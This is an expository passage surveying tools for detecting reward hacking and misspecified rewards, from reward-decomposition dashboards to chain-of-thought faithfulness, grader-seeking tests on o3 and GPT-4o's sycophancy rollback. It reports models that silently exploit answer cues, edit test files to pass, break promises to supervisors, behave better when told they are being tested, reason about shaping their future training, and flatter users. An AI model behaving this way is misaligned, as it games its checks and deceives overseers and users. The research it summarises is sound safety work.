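Feit and colleagues demonstrate the tool on SWIM, with user satisfaction, revenue and running costs as the channels. The learner had run for more than 22,000 steps and settled into a stable policy. Assuming the episode's steps are numbered from 1, the application started the episode with ten servers and was adding optional content to 10% of requests.

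Traffic peaked briefly at step 2, then rose between steps 4 and 6 and stayed high. By then the learner had removed two servers, and satisfaction had dropped. The learner responded by cutting optional content to zero, which restored satisfaction and lowered revenue. It changed nothing from step 7 to step 13.

During almost the whole episode, adding a server had the highest value in the revenue channel, even though SWIM's revenue term does not include the number of servers. Feit and colleagues explain that extra servers would reduce the load, so the learner could bring back optional content without hurting satisfaction. If revenue were the only goal, turning the optional content up at once would be simpler. But the channel's values assume that the whole learner makes the later decisions, and it would probably turn the content down again as soon as pages slowed. The revenue bars therefore depend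 on how the learner is expected to behave later, and an engineer who reads them as showing only what is best for revenue will misunderstand them.

Step 13 was the last one before the learner finally added a server. Changing nothing narrowly beat adding a server, and removing one came far behind. The published chart has no printed values, but these invented ones reproduce the pattern:

| Action at step 13 | Satisfaction | Revenue | Running costs | Sum |
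|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| Add a server | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.1 |
| Remove a server | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Satisfaction has the tallest bar but hardly distinguishes between the two leading actions. Without running costs, adding a server would win by 2.1 to 1.9. Feit and colleagues found the same in the real data, where the small influence of running costs decided the choice. The written explanation that Metzger and colleagues added later could mislead a developer here. It names the channel that dominated the decision, which would be satisfaction, so the developer might adjust the wrong weight.

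The developer can also use the bars to estimate how far to adjust a weight. In the invented example, the learner would add a server if the weight on running costs fell from 1 to below 0.5, or if the weight on revenue rose from 2 to above about 3.3. These are only first estimates, because new weights lead to a new policy and every value in the table depends on the policy. The developer would have to retrain the learner and check the result. Feit and colleagues suggest using the display in this way but do not report trying it.

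SWIM's penalty for changes also makes the result harder to interpret because it applies in all three channels. The narrow result at step 13 may be due as much to this penalty as to the price of a server, and the bars don't show the two effects separately. Giving the penalty its own channel would make its effect visible.

Whether the learner behaved badly in this episode depends on the operator's priorities. Cutting optional content is reasonable for a business that cares most about fast pages and low bills, but a business that earns most of its revenue from recommendations might call it a bug.

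### What 54 people could read from the dashboard

In early 2023, Metzger and colleagues tested whether people could use XRL-DINE. Their 54 participants explored a dashboard with 21 time steps from SWIM while answering eight multiple-choice questions online about why the system was in a certain state, why the learner had chosen one action over another, and which goals it was pursuing. The researchers withheld the reward formula so that participants had to rely on the dashboard.

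On average, participants answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with an expected 21% for random guessing. A third of participants got all eight right. The share of correct answers ranged from 61% to 94% depending on the question, and participants took an average of 77 seconds per answer.

The questionnaire also contained control questions to check whether people had understood the introduction. The 22 participants who answered all of these correctly scored 82% on the main questions, so the other 32 must have averaged about 71%. People who had misunderstood part of the introduction did nearly as well, so at least some of the main questions probably required little more than finding the right part of the screen.

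Of participants' ratings of the tool's usefulness, 64% were positive and 15% were negative. Ratings of its ease of use were less positive (53% positive, 28% negative), and almost a third of participants had trouble learning to use it.

The study had no comparison group. Metzger and colleagues argue that one would have been unfair, because people without the tool could only have guessed. This is convincing for questions about the goals behind a decision, which the raw data do not contain. It is less convincing for questions about the system's state, because participants only had to tell real changes from steps on which the learner did nothing, and an ordinary log of actions would have shown them that. Even for the harder questions, a second group could have used plain reward decomposition, which would have shown what XRL-DINE's selection of moments adds. Metzger and colleagues suggest such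 comparisons for later work.

Most participants (82%) were students or academic researchers, and 11% worked in industry. Scores did not differ significantly by degree or job, but with only about six people from industry, the study had little chance of detecting a difference.

For reward misspecification, the most important limit is that participants did not have to find a faulty reward. They were asked what the learner was doing and which goal it was serving, and they could answer every question correctly without noticing that the reward was badly designed. The reward formula was hidden and nobody had stated what the operator wanted, so participants had nothing to compare the behaviour with.

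### Reward bars with a comparison group

An earlier laboratory experiment, reported in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), did have a comparison group. Its 124 participants, who had no training in computer science or AI, watched a reinforcement learning agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. The reward had six channels, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones.

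One group saw only the game. A second also saw reward bars, a third saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the learner's estimates, and a fourth saw both. At each decision point, participants predicted the learner's choice, then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation, if any. At the end, they described in their own words how the learner made decisions.

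People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. People who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also did significantly better than those who did not. The difference for saliency maps was weaker and could more easily be due to chance.

The reward bars also revealed a bug. The learner predicted large penalties for damaging its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy and would never have deliberately attacked a friend. Anderson and colleagues traced this to the learning method, which estimates the value of the learner's behaviour with its random exploratory actions included. Those actions had sometimes hit friendly units during training, and the estimates still reflected this after exploration stopped. In a live system that never stops exploring, the same prediction could be correct. Eight participants, all of whom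 had seen reward bars, described this "paranoia".

This is the best evidence that ordinary people can use reward bars to find a fault, and it is modest. If the groups were about equal in size, only one in eight people who saw the bars mentioned the fault. The fault was also in the value estimates, not the reward function, which was working as intended. Reward bars are especially suited to exposing such a fault because they plot the value estimates directly.

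The explanations did not reliably help people predict the learner's next choice. When it made a counter-intuitive move, every group did no better than guessing. At three other decision points, people with no explanation did best and people with both kinds did worst. Several people in the group with both kinds complained of too much information, and that group ran out of time more often than the other three combined. At four decision points, at least 75% of the people with no explanation predicted correctly. People without a tool can therefore sometimes do better than guessing, which weakens the argument for leaving out a comparison group.

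### Telling one goal from another

To detect a faulty reward, an engineer has to work out what a learner is actually pursuing. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, recommend testing this ability. Researchers train several learners on different rewards in the same environment, show people an explanation of one of them, and ask which goal it has. Because the researchers know the right answer, they don't have to rely on whether people feel that they understand.

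Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran such a test with 100 people recruited online. They used the game Ms. Pacman, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can briefly hunt the ghosts after eating an energy pill. One learner earned reward for eating dots, another for eating pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it stayed alive, so its goal was to die as fast as possible.

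Each participant answered four questions for each of four explanation tools. With four goals to choose from, guessing would give 25%.

| What the tool provides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the learner in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| A text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A description of its next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map | 22.5% |

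The two tools that look ahead did better than the two that explain only the next action, which makes sense because a single step to the left is compatible with all four goals. Even with the video, people were wrong almost half the time. Of the 100 answers about the learner whose goal was to die, 21 gave its goal as survival.

Some of the correct answers in the overall scores were easy to get. People who saw the expected rewards identified the suicidal learner 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. For the other three goals they were close to chance. People who saw descriptions of the next action identified the learner that was trying to survive 46.5% of the time, but this may have been because people answered "survive" more often than anything else, whatever they saw. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.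 The neural network apparently relied on different parts of the screen than people expected for each goal.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With the videos, people who felt very confident were right 60.3% of the time, and those who felt unconfident 31.2%. With descriptions of the next action, the very confident were right only 20.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Participants said they understood these descriptions almost as well as the videos (3.50 and 3.56 on a five-point scale), but they were only about half as accurate with them. An operator who asks engineers which tool they find clearest could easily choose one that does not work.

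Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the instructions confusing, that the survey did not check whether they were still paying attention, and that the learners sometimes played badly, which obscured their goals. The participants were also members of the public who spent a median of 14 minutes on the survey, and professional engineers with more time might do better. On the other hand, the four goals were deliberately distinct, and participants chose from a list that contained the right answer. An engineer looking for a misspecified reward has no such list, and the real goal may differ from the intended one much less than the four goals differed from each other.

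These results are consistent with the 76% for XRL-DINE because the two studies measured different skills. XRL-DINE's users had to read bars marked "revenue" and "user satisfaction" correctly. None of the four tools in the Ms. Pacman test labelled the goals, and a bar marked "survival" would have given away the answer. When a label is wrong, an engineer has to infer the goal from the behaviour, which people did poorly in the Ms. Pacman test.

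### Looking for failures and planted faults

Other tools start from a failure. A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) presents a program that searches for small changes to a learner's recent actions that would have prevented a failure, such as braking one step earlier before a crash. In a highway simulation, the program found at least one such change for 89% of the crashes.

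They then tested the explanations on 60 people in two groups. One group saw ten crashes and the alternative actions that would have prevented them. The other saw the same kind of explanation without the alternatives, so it identified only the action to change. Everyone then judged nine more crashes without help.

| | Full alternative | Action to change only |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the action to change | 42.59% | 42.22% |
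| Found a way to prevent the crash | 17.03% | 18.5% |

The additional information made no significant difference. Yet people who received it found the explanations more useful and reported being significantly more confident that they understood the learner. The test was demanding because people had to apply what they had learned to new crashes, whereas an engineer would normally have the explanation for the crash under investigation.

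A developer must also tell ACTER what counts as a failure before it can search for a way to avoid one. This works for crashes, but not for a reward fault that nobody has recognised. For example, ACTER could not help with Meta's chatbot saying goodbye too early until somebody decided that early goodbyes were a failure.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search a library of an agent's recorded behaviour by filling in menus. They can request, for example, clips of a car that starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle and ends in lane 4. The program translates the request into temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually" and "until", and finds the clips that match. It doesn't need access to a value function, so it could also be used on policy gradient learners.

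In a first test, laypeople matched requests, descriptions and clips with success rates of around 90% on four of six questions. For a second test, closer to real debugging, Amitai and colleagues built a simulated driver with a planted fault that made it start trying to hit other vehicles once it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Eight graduate students looked for the trigger with ASQ-IT, and five others used HIGHLIGHTS, an existing tool that automatically selects important moments.

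Four of the eight ASQ-IT users identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance, so how they revised their theories is more informative. Six of the ASQ-IT users revised their first theory after requesting clips to test it, and four of those six improved their score. The HIGHLIGHTS users started with better theories on average, but three of them abandoned the correct trigger for a vaguer one. They could not request the clips that would have shown which was right.

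Participants knew that the driver had a fault and had seen two clips of it before the main task. The fault was also a switch between two policies, whereas a learner with a faulty reward may behave consistently, with no visible moment of failure. ASQ-IT would still be useful to an engineer who suspects a particular exploit and wants examples of it, provided that the menus include the relevant features. For example, the engineer could request "clips in which optional content rises while requests go unanswered" only if somebody had defined both conditions.

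### Chatbots and newer uses of decomposition

XRL-DINE's developers have since worked on making explanations conversational. In their user study, Metzger and colleagues suggested that a language model could answer follow-up questions, because people normally ask for explanations in a dialogue. *Chat4XAI Explains Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions*, from paluno, the same software institute at the University of Duisburg-Essen, describes a chatbot that Metzger, Jone Bartel and Jan Laufer built for developers, providers and users of self-adaptive systems.

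A chatbot could help the people who struggled with the dashboard, but its fluent answers could also raise confidence without raising accuracy, as ACTER's fuller explanations did. A chatbot that describes the values of the reward channels can only report on goals that have a channel.

Decomposition is still in use. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applies it to several cooperating learners that adjust how video is compressed for virtual and augmented reality, whereas XRL-DINE could explain only one learner at a time. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) lists decomposition among the current methods for explaining learners in wireless networks, including a version that shows the value of each subtask as a heat map.

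### Which reward errors the channels can reveal

Decomposition is most useful for errors in the weights. A conflict between goals appears as a conflict between bars, which show how much each goal affects the decision in practice. For SWIM, this is more informative than the weights alone, because their effect depends on traffic. If revenue overrides satisfaction whenever the site is busy, an engineer can see it in the display. Someone still has to judge whether the compromise is wrong, but an operator can make that judgment.

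Errors inside a single channel are harder to notice. SWIM's satisfaction curve gives about as much reward for speeding up a page that is already fast as for speeding up one so slow that it is nearly unusable. An operator who disagrees with that weighting would have to compare the satisfaction bars across situations to notice it, because the other channels in any one situation don't reveal the error.

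When a reward is a poor proxy for the goal, there are only hints of the problem. For example, SWIM's revenue term counts every request that arrives, even if the application never answers it. Suppose 100 requests arrive per second, and each earns 1 without optional content and 1.5 with it. The servers can answer all 100 without optional content but only 60 with it.

| | Requests answered | Revenue in the formula | Revenue from answered requests |
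|---|---|---|---|
| No optional content | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Optional content for everyone | 60 | 150 | 90 |

The revenue bar would favour optional content, which loses the operator money, but a tall bar marked "revenue" would not look suspicious. An engineer might conclude that revenue is weighted too heavily and reduce the weight, which would hide the error without correcting it. XRL-DINE's dashboard also plots how many requests the application handles, and an engineer who noticed that number falling while expected revenue rose would have reason to check the formula. Spotting the error requires comparing a channel's label with the learner's behaviour, as in the Ms. Pacman test.

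The automatic flags may not help either. XRL-DINE flags a decision only when the learner chooses an action other than the best one for some channel. If an exploit raises the expected reward in every channel, or raises it in one and makes no difference to the others, the channels do not conflict and the tool flags nothing. The tomato-watering robot described earlier could stand in the sprinkler without ever triggering a flag, and its bar for watered plants would be tall because false measurements raise the expected reward just as true ones do.

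Decomposition cannot show a goal that nobody wrote into the reward. The bars always add up to the learner's total estimate, so the chart looks complete whatever the reward omits. Suppose two companies run the same system with the same reward, which ignores electricity use, and only one of them wants to save electricity. Their dashboards would be identical, although the reward is misspecified only for that company. Decomposition also cannot show errors of scope. If SWIM measures latency only at the servers, no bar can reflect delays on users' phones.

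A developer can partly get around this by adding a channel for electricity use with a weight of zero. The system would learn to predict electricity use under its current policy, and the prediction would appear beside the other bars without affecting any decision. For this to work, the log must include measurements of electricity use, and someone must think to add the channel.

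## Explaining language models that learn from feedback

XRL-DINE's reward bars need a value function for each goal, which language models that learn from feedback usually lack. Their training, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, scores several attempts and makes the successful ones more likely, so it doesn't need to predict how much reward each action will lead to. Some methods train a value function alongside the model, but it normally predicts the total reward from a given point on, not the reward for each goal. Each action is also just one word fragment chosen from many thousands, so a bar chart for each choice would hardly explain why a reply flatters the user.

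Developers can still compare scores for a finished reply. Meta had separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts, so an engineer could have seen that a particular farewell scored well on hearts, but not whether the goodbye, the exclamation marks or the warm tone had raised the score. Researchers have looked for better explanations in the model's written reasoning, in the feedback itself, and in experiments that change a model's beliefs about its reward.

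### What models write about their exploits

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text accurately described how the model reached its answer, engineers could find exploits by reading it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal that they are exploiting a faulty reward. A cue in each question showed which wrong answer would earn the reward. The models learned to exploit the cues systematically but seldom mentioned them in their explanations.

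Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a similar set-up and tried to make models admit what they were doing. Their cues included a sentence stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and a snippet of data that seemed to leak the answer. In 90% of the training questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer and the model earned reward for choosing it. The measure of interest is the share of all answers that are silent exploits:

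$$\text{silent exploits} = \text{share of answers that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those that admit it}).$$

After reinforcement learning, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model followed the cues at least 99% of the time. Its output disclosed this in 11% of those cases, so 88% of all its answers exploited the cues without disclosing it.

As a remedy, Turpin and colleagues trained the model before reinforcement learning to acknowledge cues that changed its answers. They collected cases in which a cue had changed the answer without appearing in the model's reasoning. Another language model edited the reasoning to acknowledge the cue, and the first model trained on the edited versions. This training used two kinds of cue, and the main results are for five others. On those five, the admission rate rose from 8% to 43% after this training, and then to 94% during reinforcement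 learning. The model still exploited nearly every cue, but only 6% of its answers did so without acknowledging it.

A third model had learned to ignore cues instead. Before reinforcement learning, it looked like the safest of the three, with silent exploits in 2.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for the model that had learned to admit them. After reinforcement learning, its rate was 99%. The faulty reward had taught it to follow cues again, and its earlier training had left it even less likely to mention them. Developers who test models before live learning begins could therefore choose the wrong one.

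The admissions have limits too. Turpin and colleagues told the judge which cue to look for, but an engineer with a live system would not know the cue. The admissions became vaguer during reinforcement learning. Early ones often named both the answer the cue favoured and the answer the evidence supported, while later ones mostly noted only that there was a hint.

False admissions would cause more trouble in a live system than in this experiment, where almost every answer was an exploit by the end. Before reinforcement learning, the model admitted 43% of exploits and wrongly claimed an influence in about 3% of the other cases. If the same rates held for a service in which 1% of 100,000 replies were exploits, engineers would find 430 true admissions and about 2,970 false ones, so only about one admission in eight would be true.

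Models seem more likely to mention an exploit when it takes more thinking. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that models often reveal an exploit in their reasoning when it needs several steps and a lot of exploration, but frequently leave out simple ones. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) studies a simple exploit in code repair, where the model writes a table of the answers that the visible tests expect while its reasoning describes a genuine analysis of the bug.

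Newer measurements from larger models also show a gap between reasoning and action. Højmark and colleagues tested two saved versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, in settings designed to bring out reward-seeking. The models wrote about the grader, the automated process that scores their output, in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model took such actions without writing about the grader. The paper also cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.8. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the model's internal activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader without writing about it.

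Long reasoning can be hard to interpret even when it mentions the grader. OpenAI found that by the end of o3's run, some of the model's reasoning about tests and graders had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model's description of its finished work can also mislead. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first mistook several of the model's solutions for honest work that a buggy grader had marked as cheating, because the model had described its code as using slightly different numbers from the ones it used. Rewarding the reasoning itself is not a simple remedy. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a reward model scores only the text and can rate a plausible explanation above a true one.

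A more basic problem is that a system that learns from users may exploit a reward that plays no part in its reasoning. Meta's chatbot, for example, could have learned to say goodbye simply because farewells scored well, without any representation of hearts or rewards. Even a perfectly accurate account of its reasoning would then omit the exploit.

### Reading the feedback before training on it

An engineer can also look for problems in the feedback before a model learns from it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for data in which people chose the better of two replies to the same prompt.

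For each pair of replies, the tool turns each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then describes the difference using 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of the feature, such as "uses emojis". A second model checks the description against 300 further pairs, and the tool drops descriptions that do not fit. Finally, a regression estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning, holding reply length constant.

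Movva and colleagues applied this method to seven datasets. On average, the features captured 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing, so they leave out a good part of what people respond to. Three outside researchers judged 41 of 47 predictive features to be helpful.

The clearest warning came from LMArena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot replies. Refusing the user's request lowered a reply's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, more than any other feature. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, the refusals were typically correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning replies often contained unsafe material. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the resulting data. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give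 25%), and its other abilities did not get worse.

An older method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), has language models propose written principles that would explain people's choices. Movva and colleagues compared it with their own tool, which found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences. The older method also missed the unsafe preferences on LMArena.

Used exactly as published, such a tool could easily have failed to show Meta that hearts cluster at goodbyes. The tool needs two replies to each message, and Meta's logs contain only one, with or without a heart. If Meta had generated a second reply to a user's farewell, both replies would probably have said goodbye, and the tool finds only features on which the two replies differ. The correlation appears when one compares the end of one chat with the middle of another.

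An adapted version that compared replies across conversations would have had a better chance of finding the pattern, which was strong. Suppose 10,000 of the million logged replies contained "bye". At the average rate of 10%, about 1,000 of them would have had hearts, but replies with "bye" were twice as likely to have one, so about 2,000 would have. Chance cannot explain a difference of that size, and an engineer who thought of counting the word would have found it without any special tool. A feature extractor is useful because nobody has to think of the word first, but with only 32 features, it might have missed something so rare. Fewer than 1% of the baseline chatbot's replies contained "bye", while the rarest feature that Movva and colleagues give as an example occurs in 4% of the data.

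Someone would also have had to recognise the danger, because a line reading "says a friendly goodbye: preferred" looks harmless and the tool reports correlations without their causes. Finding the cause can require reading the examples, as one published result shows. In the Community Alignment dataset, replies that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to be preferred. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions people had asked. Hostility to the subject was a less likely explanation, since most of the raters leaned to the political centre or left. A reward model could still learn to score the subject lower even where it is relevant, much as Meta's learned to score goodbyes higher.

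Explaining the reward model directly avoids the need for pairs. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applies a sparse autoencoder to an already trained reward model with 7 billion parameters and looks for the features that most raise or lower its score. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues build the features into the reward model, which computes its score from them, so an engineer can see how much each one contributed. This is the nearest equivalent to reward bars for a chatbot. If Meta's heart model had worked this way and "farewell" had been one of its features, an engineer could have seen that feature raising the scores of cheerful replies mid-conversation.

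All these methods miss some kinds of fault. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because their representation of a reply is unlikely to capture whether it is right. Their tool therefore cannot show when people approve of false answers, which is one of the main risks of learning from ratings. Feedback data also covers only behaviour that earlier versions of a system produced and that the operator kept. Composer's broken tool calls would not have appeared in an analysis of its training examples, because Cursor had discarded them.

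### Testing what a model is aiming at

A model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help its users behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separate them by changing what the model believes the grader wants. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. In the other's, the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

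$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of single quotes in copy 1} - \text{rate of single quotes in copy 2}.$$

The gap is positive when the model follows the grader and negative when it follows users. To compare results across tests, Højmark and colleagues convert the rates to log-odds, so that they can still detect a change in a habit the model almost always or almost never shows.

Each part of the design addresses a difficulty. If the documents described only the grader's taste, a model that adopted it might have inferred that users share it. If a prompt stated the preferences, a capable model might recognise a test and act on what it thought the testers wanted. peralice's tentative results for Claude Fable 5.2 suggest that this latter concern is realistic. In one test environment that offered a tempting shortcut, the model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement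 that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

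They then applied the method to four saved versions of o3 from one training run. Across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law, though the rise was uncertain on some tests. When two parties other than the grader disagreed, the gap changed little, which makes it unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

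A further experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

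In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The 87% is close to how often the late version broke its promise before it had seen any documents, so telling it that graders want results changed little. Telling it that they want honesty made it keep its word, which shows that its honesty depended heavily on what it expected to be rewarded for.

The method also found a larger gap in favour of the grader in two reward-hacking models than in the originals. Redwood Research supplied the models, which had learned through reinforcement learning to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On a simple matter of coding style, the average gap was 86 percentage points for a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For a model based on Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests,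 so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

These results fit the prediction of van der Weij and colleagues that varied training favours reward-seeking, but they come from a single run with no safety training and mostly short tasks. A gap of zero on a new model would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

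Live feedback adds two complications. First, when a chatbot learns from hearts or thumbs, the user is also the grader, so instead of contrasting the two, a tester would have to contrast what users rate highly with what serves them well. Second, the method detects only exploits that depend on beliefs about reward. If Meta's chatbot had learned to say goodbye without any belief that goodbyes earn hearts, documents about what earns hearts might not change its behaviour.

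The coding tests also needed 36 retrained copies of each saved version of o3. An operator could answer a single question with two copies, but retraining even two copies after every update would be demanding for a model that changes every five hours.

### Reasoning about future training

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report a related tendency in the language model GLM-5.3, which occasionally considered how its actions might shape later versions of itself. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely. The researchers were not looking for this tendency but noticed it while reading transcripts from standard tests, which had not mentioned training or future models.

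In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it believed its developers wanted. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so keep those goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning developed from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, but they have not tested this. They urge developers to search for such reasoning throughout training, because it matters most while the model is still changing.

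For an online learner, the belief that today's actions affect tomorrow's model is correct. A model that behaved well only to influence its training would have to keep doing so for as long as the system kept learning, which limits the scope for pretence. But this limit is weak where feedback is as sparse as Meta's hearts, because a model that could predict which conversations would produce no feedback would have little reason to behave well in them.

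### The record in live systems

None of these studies reports a tool finding an exploit in a live feedback loop before staff or users noticed it. Tests revealed GLM-5.3's reasoning, which was not an exploit. The LMArena result comes closest because real users cast the votes, but Movva and colleagues analysed a stored dataset. Earlier research had also already found that training on LMArena data made models less safe. Their tool traced this known problem to particular votes, which could then be corrected.

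Højmark and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between grader and developer repeatedly during training, since a sudden rise might mean the grader has begun to reward something its developers did not intend. They add that nobody has yet shown that the measure can detect reward hacking during a training run.

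## Monitoring, release tests and repairing the reward

Companies found the exploits they have disclosed by checking usage figures, reading replies by hand and reviewing complaints. In every case, people were already using the affected model. The table also includes a case not yet described, in which OpenAI's models began to mention goblins habitually.

| Exploit | What gave it away | Who noticed | Had it reached users? | What changed |
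|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer asked questions instead of editing | A falling share of edits | Cursor's staff | Yes, in the live product | The reward function |
| Meta's test models said goodbye too early | Replies read by hand, then a count of "bye" | Researchers | Yes, in a live test | Researchers favoured a lower weight on hearts |
| GPT-4o flattered people | Complaints and early usage signals | Users and staff | Yes, after full release | The system prompt, then a return to the earlier version |
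| OpenAI's models mentioned goblins | Complaints, then word counts | Users and staff | Yes, over several versions | OpenAI removed a reward signal and filtered training data |

Composer's editing rate was a useful signal because it fell while the exploit kept the reward from falling. Jackson and colleagues do not say how Cursor found the broken tool calls.

Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by comparing replies from the three versions of Meta's chatbot. They warn that reading replies this way does not scale and can miss finer changes. Counting takes much less work once somebody knows what to count. By a standard calculation, engineers need about 1,300 replies per version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise in "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0% of replies. They need about 1.7 million for the same chance of detecting the 9.7% rise in hearts, because hearts are so rare. They can generate the 1,300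 replies from stored prompts before anyone uses the new version.

### How the GPT-4o update passed review

OpenAI's review had four main parts. Fixed sets of prompts tested the model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

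For the April 2025 update, the fixed tests generally looked good and the A/B test suggested that people liked the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and was already researching mirroring and emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI chose the favourable results over their impressions and launched the update.

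Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, which summarises the New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that management approved it because users came back more often. If OpenAI's account is right, the company mainly needed better tests, whereas the newspaper's account implies that it already knew about the problem and needed a different rule for deciding whether to release a model.

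OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April the model was clearly not working as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach a great many of them.

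### What became of the promised changes

OpenAI announced that it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process, and improve its offline and A/B tests generally;
- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release;
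- check more thoroughly whether models follow its published guidelines;
- announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

The sycophancy tests arrived within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main chat model scored 0.052 on an offline test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same scorer, or a similar one, produced the test results, part of the measured improvement could come from flattery that the scorer fails to recognise. The published results do not show whether this happened.

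OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test set for emotional reliance in October 2025, and *GPT-5.1* added early measurements of such reliance in live use. Live measurements can detect changes in how people use a model, while the offline tests focus on long conversations close to the worst case.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes a pilot that tested a later model before release by replaying real conversations. Engineers took de-identified conversations with an earlier model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. This tests a model on real requests without exposing anyone to it. But users' requests change over time. The method also doesn't show how the user would have responded to the new reply, so it could miss flattery that builds up over a conversation.

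The promise to block launches is harder to check, because a launch that never happened usually leaves no public record.

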